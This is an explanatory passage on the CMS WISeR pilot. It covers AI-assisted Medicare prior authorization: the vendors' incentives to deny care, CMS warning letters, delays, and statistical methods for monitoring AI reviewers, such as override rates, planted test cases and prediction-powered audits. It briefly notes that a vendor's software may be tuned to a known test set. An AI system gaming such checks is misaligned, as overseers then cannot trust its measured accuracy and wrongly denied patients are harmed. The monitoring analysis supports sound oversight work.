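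The company loses this payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets approval, or if an appeal succeeds and Medicare pays the bill. If CMS has already paid the company, it takes the money back. But the company also earns nothing for approving a request, so an overturned denial leaves it worse off than an approval only by the cost of the extra work. If 30% of its wrong denials were overturned, the company would still earn an average of $679 per wrong denial.

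Appeals are also likely to be rare in WISeR, because the doctor must first provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the claim denied, whereas a Medicare Advantage patient can appeal as soon as the plan refuses a request. If a WISeR patient goes without the treatment, there is no denied claim to appeal, and the company keeps its payment.

The quality multiplier is 100% for companies that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for those with 60% to 84%, and 90% for the rest. In the example, the worst score costs a company $97 per denial, and it could make up the loss by issuing 11% more denials. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, considers such reductions too small to offset the incentive to deny care. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the multiplier reflects accuracy and timeliness, so patients' later outcomes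 do not yet affect it.

CMS has stronger sanctions, including withholding payments and removing a company from the pilot. It also argues that companies have a reason to decide correctly the first time, because they must review unlimited resubmissions but can collect only one payment per patient and service within 120 days. That argument is reasonable when doctors resubmit, but if a doctor gives up after one refusal, the company has no further review costs.

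Payments are also a slow signal. Doctors had until 28 July to resubmit requests refused at the end of March, so CMS could not settle the first quarter's payments until almost seven months after the launch.

### The letters of February and March 2026

CMS acted on other signals within weeks. The letters below became public on 27 October through EFF's lawsuit, and *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes their contents. The second column gives the time since 5 January, when the companies began to accept requests.

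| Date | Days | Company | Problem that CMS raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | 32 | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| 20 February | 46 | Innovaccer, Ohio | The online portal had missed its extended deadline of 5 February |
| 27 February | 53 | Zyter, Arizona | Doctors and patients had received no decision letters, and the handling of complaints seemed inadequate |
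| 17 March | 71 | Virtix Health, Washington | Doctors had complained, letters were blank or incomplete, and denial patterns raised questions |

Most of these problems were easy to recognise. CMS expected decisions within three days, so a case that had waited 23 days for its letter was overdue whatever the patient's condition. Reviewers could see that without case-mix adjustment, a comparison group or a long run of data. The denial patterns at Virtix are harder to judge, and CMS said only that they raised questions about whether the company was following the programme's guidance.

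Genzeon replied that it took "full responsibility" and had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter said that it had joined about a month after the others, that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review, and that it was meeting its deadlines by 28 February. The released records contain no written reply from Innovaccer or Virtix.

CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold the company's payments. EFF and Representative Suzan DelBene, a Democrat from Washington, say CMS did the same with Virtix. Virtix denied this in Healthcare Dive's *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (2026), saying it worked with CMS to improve its processes and expected periodic recommendations.

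The public had to wait much longer than CMS for this information. In June, 31 House Democrats wrote that CMS had released no comprehensive data, and asked for the appeal rate, the share of denials overturned and when CMS would release its first audit (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026). CMS told Healthcare Dive that it would reply to the members directly.

### Waiting times and harm

Measured waiting time depends on which step counts as the end, so a company can meet the three-day target while its patients wait far longer. CMS had told lawmakers that decisions took one to three days. But a doctor also needs a tracking number to bill for an approved treatment, and Medicare's systems can take another 24 to 36 hours to create one. One provider in Ohio reported waiting more than a month and a half for a number. Hanson cites an April survey in which 16 Washington hospitals said that procedures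 they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved.

Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The records EFF obtained come closer to evidence of harm. In a feedback form about Innovaccer, one provider described three patients in severe pain who cried at the bedside because they had heard nothing about their spinal procedures. Such reports are credible as accounts of individual cases, and pain during a delay is itself a harm. But the people who fill in a feedback form are not a random sample of doctors, so their responses cannot show how many patients suffered.

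Other burdens would not appear in any of the planned clinical measures. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours each way for his back injections. In February he learned on arrival that he needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later.

Researchers would have to compare outcomes in the six states with those elsewhere to find out whether the pilot harms patients overall. CMS chose the states partly to allow such comparisons. It cites an evaluation of an earlier prior authorization programme, for non-emergency ambulance trips, which found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. That result is somewhat reassuring about the general approach, but it provides little evidence about AI or pain treatment.

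### Why the denial counts are hard to read

Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved, according to EFF. These numbers justify a closer look, but they do not show that the denials were wrong, because CMS chose services it considered prone to waste.

If the counts include resubmissions, they may also exaggerate how many patients went without approval. Suppose 100 patients each need one treatment, and the company approves 50 requests and denies 50. Doctors resubmit 40 of the denied requests, and the company approves 10 and denies 30. It has then issued 80 denials and 60 approvals, but only 40 of the 100 patients are without approval.

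A low denial rate can be just as misleading. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. During that time, the company would have no denials and therefore no reversals, so it would look perfect on both measures without reviewing any requests.

The rates will also be hard to compare over time. From July 2026, doctors could become exempt from review if they had submitted at least ten requests and the company had approved at least 90% of them. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests and denies 400, and that 300 of the requests, including 15 of those denied, came from doctors who then become exempt. Without those doctors, the company denies 385 of 700 requests, so its denial rate rises from 40% to 55% even though it decides requests in the same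 way.

Ten requests are also too few to identify reliable doctors. A doctor whose requests deserve approval 80% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten approved.

### Overrides

How often clinicians reject the draft denials they check could be another early signal. If they reject many, something is probably wrong with the AI system, the clinicians' understanding of the rules, or both. If they reject very few, the system may be excellent, or the clinicians may be approving drafts without properly checking them. The table shows 1,000 draft denials from each of two invented companies.

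| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts that clinicians override | 16 | 16 |
| Correct drafts that clinicians override | 4 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of wrong drafts caught | 80% | 8% |
| Wrong final decisions | 8 | 188 |

Reviewing only the overrides would not distinguish the two companies, because 16 of the 20 were justified at each. Clinicians accepted the other 980 drafts at each company, of which 4 are wrong at Company A and 184 at Company B. If experts re-examined a random 100 accepted drafts from each company, they would probably find at most one error at A and about 19 at B.

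Very short review times suggest that clinicians are not properly assessing each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help deny more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to assess a medical record. Cigna said the software only checked billing codes for common, inexpensive procedures. Longer times are less informative, since a clinician can leave a file open without reading it.

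A company can directly measure how much clinicians rely on the AI by hiding its recommendation in a random share of cases. Suppose clinicians who don't see the recommendation deny 70% of the requests that the AI would deny, and clinicians who see it deny 97%. The advice then changes 27 of every 100 decisions on those requests. Judging whether the changes are improvements requires experts who know neither the AI's recommendation nor the clinician's decision. The randomised studies in Wisconsin and Kenya had opposite results on whether the advice improved decisions.

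Overrides also provide no information about approvals that no human checks. If an AI system wrongly approves a harmful procedure, no clinician has the chance to object.

### Planted test cases

An organisation can measure its reviewers' attentiveness faster by adding cases with known answers to their work. Airports do this with baggage scanners, which sometimes add the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag and record whether the screener notices. An insurer could likewise give its clinicians draft denials that contain deliberate mistakes. If they caught 150 of 200, their detection rate would be 75%, with a plausible range of 69% to 81%. The insurer would have this estimate within days because it would not need to wait for appeals.

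The same method is much less precise for individuals. A clinician who catches 15 of 20 planted errors also scores 75%, but the plausible range runs from 51% to 91%. Some of the planted drafts should be correct, because otherwise a clinician could score perfectly by rejecting everything. The insurer must also make sure no planted denial reaches a patient.

Planted errors may make reviewers look better than they are if the errors are more obvious than real ones, or if there are too many. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An insurer whose drafts are wrong 1% of the time should therefore plant errors sparingly, which means waiting longer for a precise estimate of the miss rate.

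Organisations can test the AI system in a similar way by running it on a fixed set of cases after every update. Suppose it decides 480 of 500 correctly before an update and 465 afterwards. Because the cases are the same, the organisation can see which answers changed. If 20 went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The same fall from 96% to 93% on two separate sets of 500 cases would be much weaker evidence, because a difference at least that large would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

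A fixed test set can also reveal faults that label-free detectors miss. When Medicare changes a coverage rule, staff can correct the answers in the test set that day and check whether the AI system's answers still match. But the set gradually stops resembling real requests, and a vendor that has seen the cases may tune its software to them. Staff therefore need to replace some of the cases regularly and keep the new ones secret.

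### Audit samples and a cheap AI reviewer

Planted cases show how well reviewers catch the planted errors, but an organisation needs an audit sample to estimate how many real decisions are wrong. Expert reviews are expensive, while an AI reviewer can read every decision cheaply but makes mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to combine the two, using the AI reviewer's verdicts for a first estimate and the experts' verdicts on a random sample to correct it.

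Suppose an AI reviewer flags 6% of 10,000 decisions as wrong. Experts then examine a random 400 of them and find that 8% are wrong, while the AI reviewer flagged only 5% of the same 400. It therefore finds three percentage points too few errors. Adding the three points to its overall figure gives

6% + (8% − 5%) = 9%

The estimate is higher than the experts' 8% because the sample happened to contain a smaller share of flagged decisions than the whole set (5% against 6%). If flagged decisions are more likely to be wrong, the sample probably contained too small a share of errors as well.

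The precision of the estimate depends on how often the AI reviewer and the experts agree about individual decisions. The 400 might divide like this:

| | Experts: wrong | Experts: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer flagged it | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| AI reviewer did not flag it | 16 | 364 | 380 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The experts and the AI reviewer disagree on only 20 of the 400 decisions. The combined estimate of 9% then has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the experts' sample alone. Without the AI reviewer, experts would need to examine about 570 decisions to match that precision, roughly 170 more.

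A poor AI reviewer can make the estimate less precise. If only 4 of its 20 flags were right, it would disagree with the experts on 44 decisions. The estimate would still be 9%, but the margin would grow to about 3.3 points, so the organisation would have done better to ignore the AI reviewer. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the AI reviewer a weight *λ*:

estimate = 8% + *λ* × (6% − 5%)

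The result is 9% when *λ* is 1 and 8%, the experts' figure, when *λ* is 0. The best value of *λ*, calculated from the data, is about 0.73 for the good AI reviewer, which gives 8.7%, and 0.12 for the poor one, which gives 8.1%.

The correction works only if the experts' sample represents all the decisions, including those that nobody appealed. Suppose all 10,000 decisions are denials and patients appealed 1,000 of them.

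| | Appealed | Not appealed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong | 600 (60%) | 300 (3.3%) | 900 (9%) |
| Flagged by the AI reviewer | 350 (35%) | 250 (2.8%) | 600 (6%) |

If the experts examined only appealed denials, they would find 60% wrong where the AI reviewer had flagged 35%. The correction would be 25 points and the estimate 31%, more than three times the true figure. Examining more appealed denials would only make the organisation more confident in the wrong answer. It can still examine appealed denials at a higher rate, for instance 200 appealed and 200 unappealed, as long as it estimates each group separately and weights the estimates 10% and 90% respectively.

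In WISeR, the unappealed group includes every patient who went without the treatment, so an audit that left out that group would miss many of the people most affected. A full audit should also include approvals, since doctors and patients have no reason to challenge them.

The experts should give their own verdicts before they see the AI reviewer's. Experts who defer to the AI will disagree with it less often, which makes the correction too small. They also need to apply the standard that matters outside the organisation, because no statistical method can correct for experts applying the wrong one. The veterans' board's reviewers did not apply that outside standard.

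### Early-warning metrics in banking

Banks faced the problem of slow outcomes long before they used modern AI. A model that predicts whether borrowers will default over several years can't be fully checked until those years have passed. In their 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to use "early warning" metrics that measure a model's performance very soon after its introduction, and to follow the trend over time. The agencies considered these metrics an important complement to later checks against actual outcomes, but not a substitute for them.

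For a lender, one such metric could be the share of borrowers who miss their first payment. Suppose this share is normally 1% and a new model doubles it. By the standard calculation, the lender could detect the change after about 790 loans, perhaps within two months of launch, whereas detecting a change in two-year defaults would take at least two years. But a fault in the payment system could also double the share by making borrowers late, so the lender would have to investigate to find the cause.

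The guidance also treated overrides as evidence. If staff often override a model, or if their overrides consistently improve on its results, the model probably needs revision. This advice is sensible for high override rates but less helpful for a low rate, which could come from either of the two companies in the earlier example.

In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with more flexible guidance that does not cover generative or agentic AI. Banks therefore have to work out for themselves how to monitor a language model that helps with lending decisions.

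### How common monitoring is

Estimates of how many organisations monitor their AI systems vary widely with the question asked. In the review that Dolin and colleagues cited in 2025, 9% of healthcare tools had a surveillance plan. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*, a survey of American hospitals published the same year by the US health department's technology office, 79% of hospitals that used predictive AI reported some evaluation or monitoring after deployment.

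Both figures could be right, because the first concerns plans for individual products and the second concerns what hospitals say they do. A hospital could answer yes after checking one model once. A more useful survey would ask when the hospital last checked each model, how many cases it examined and what result would have made it switch the model off.

Comparable figures for insurers are harder to find, although many insurers use AI. CMS cites a 2025 survey of health insurers in 16 states, in which 92% used, planned to use or planned to explore AI or machine learning, and 83% were working with outside companies to build it into their operations. These insurers may depend on their vendors for the records that monitoring requires, such as the AI's original recommendation and the software version. CMS required the WISeR companies, in its agreements with them, to report data on their decisions.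 An insurer whose contract lacks such a requirement may be unable to calculate even an override rate.
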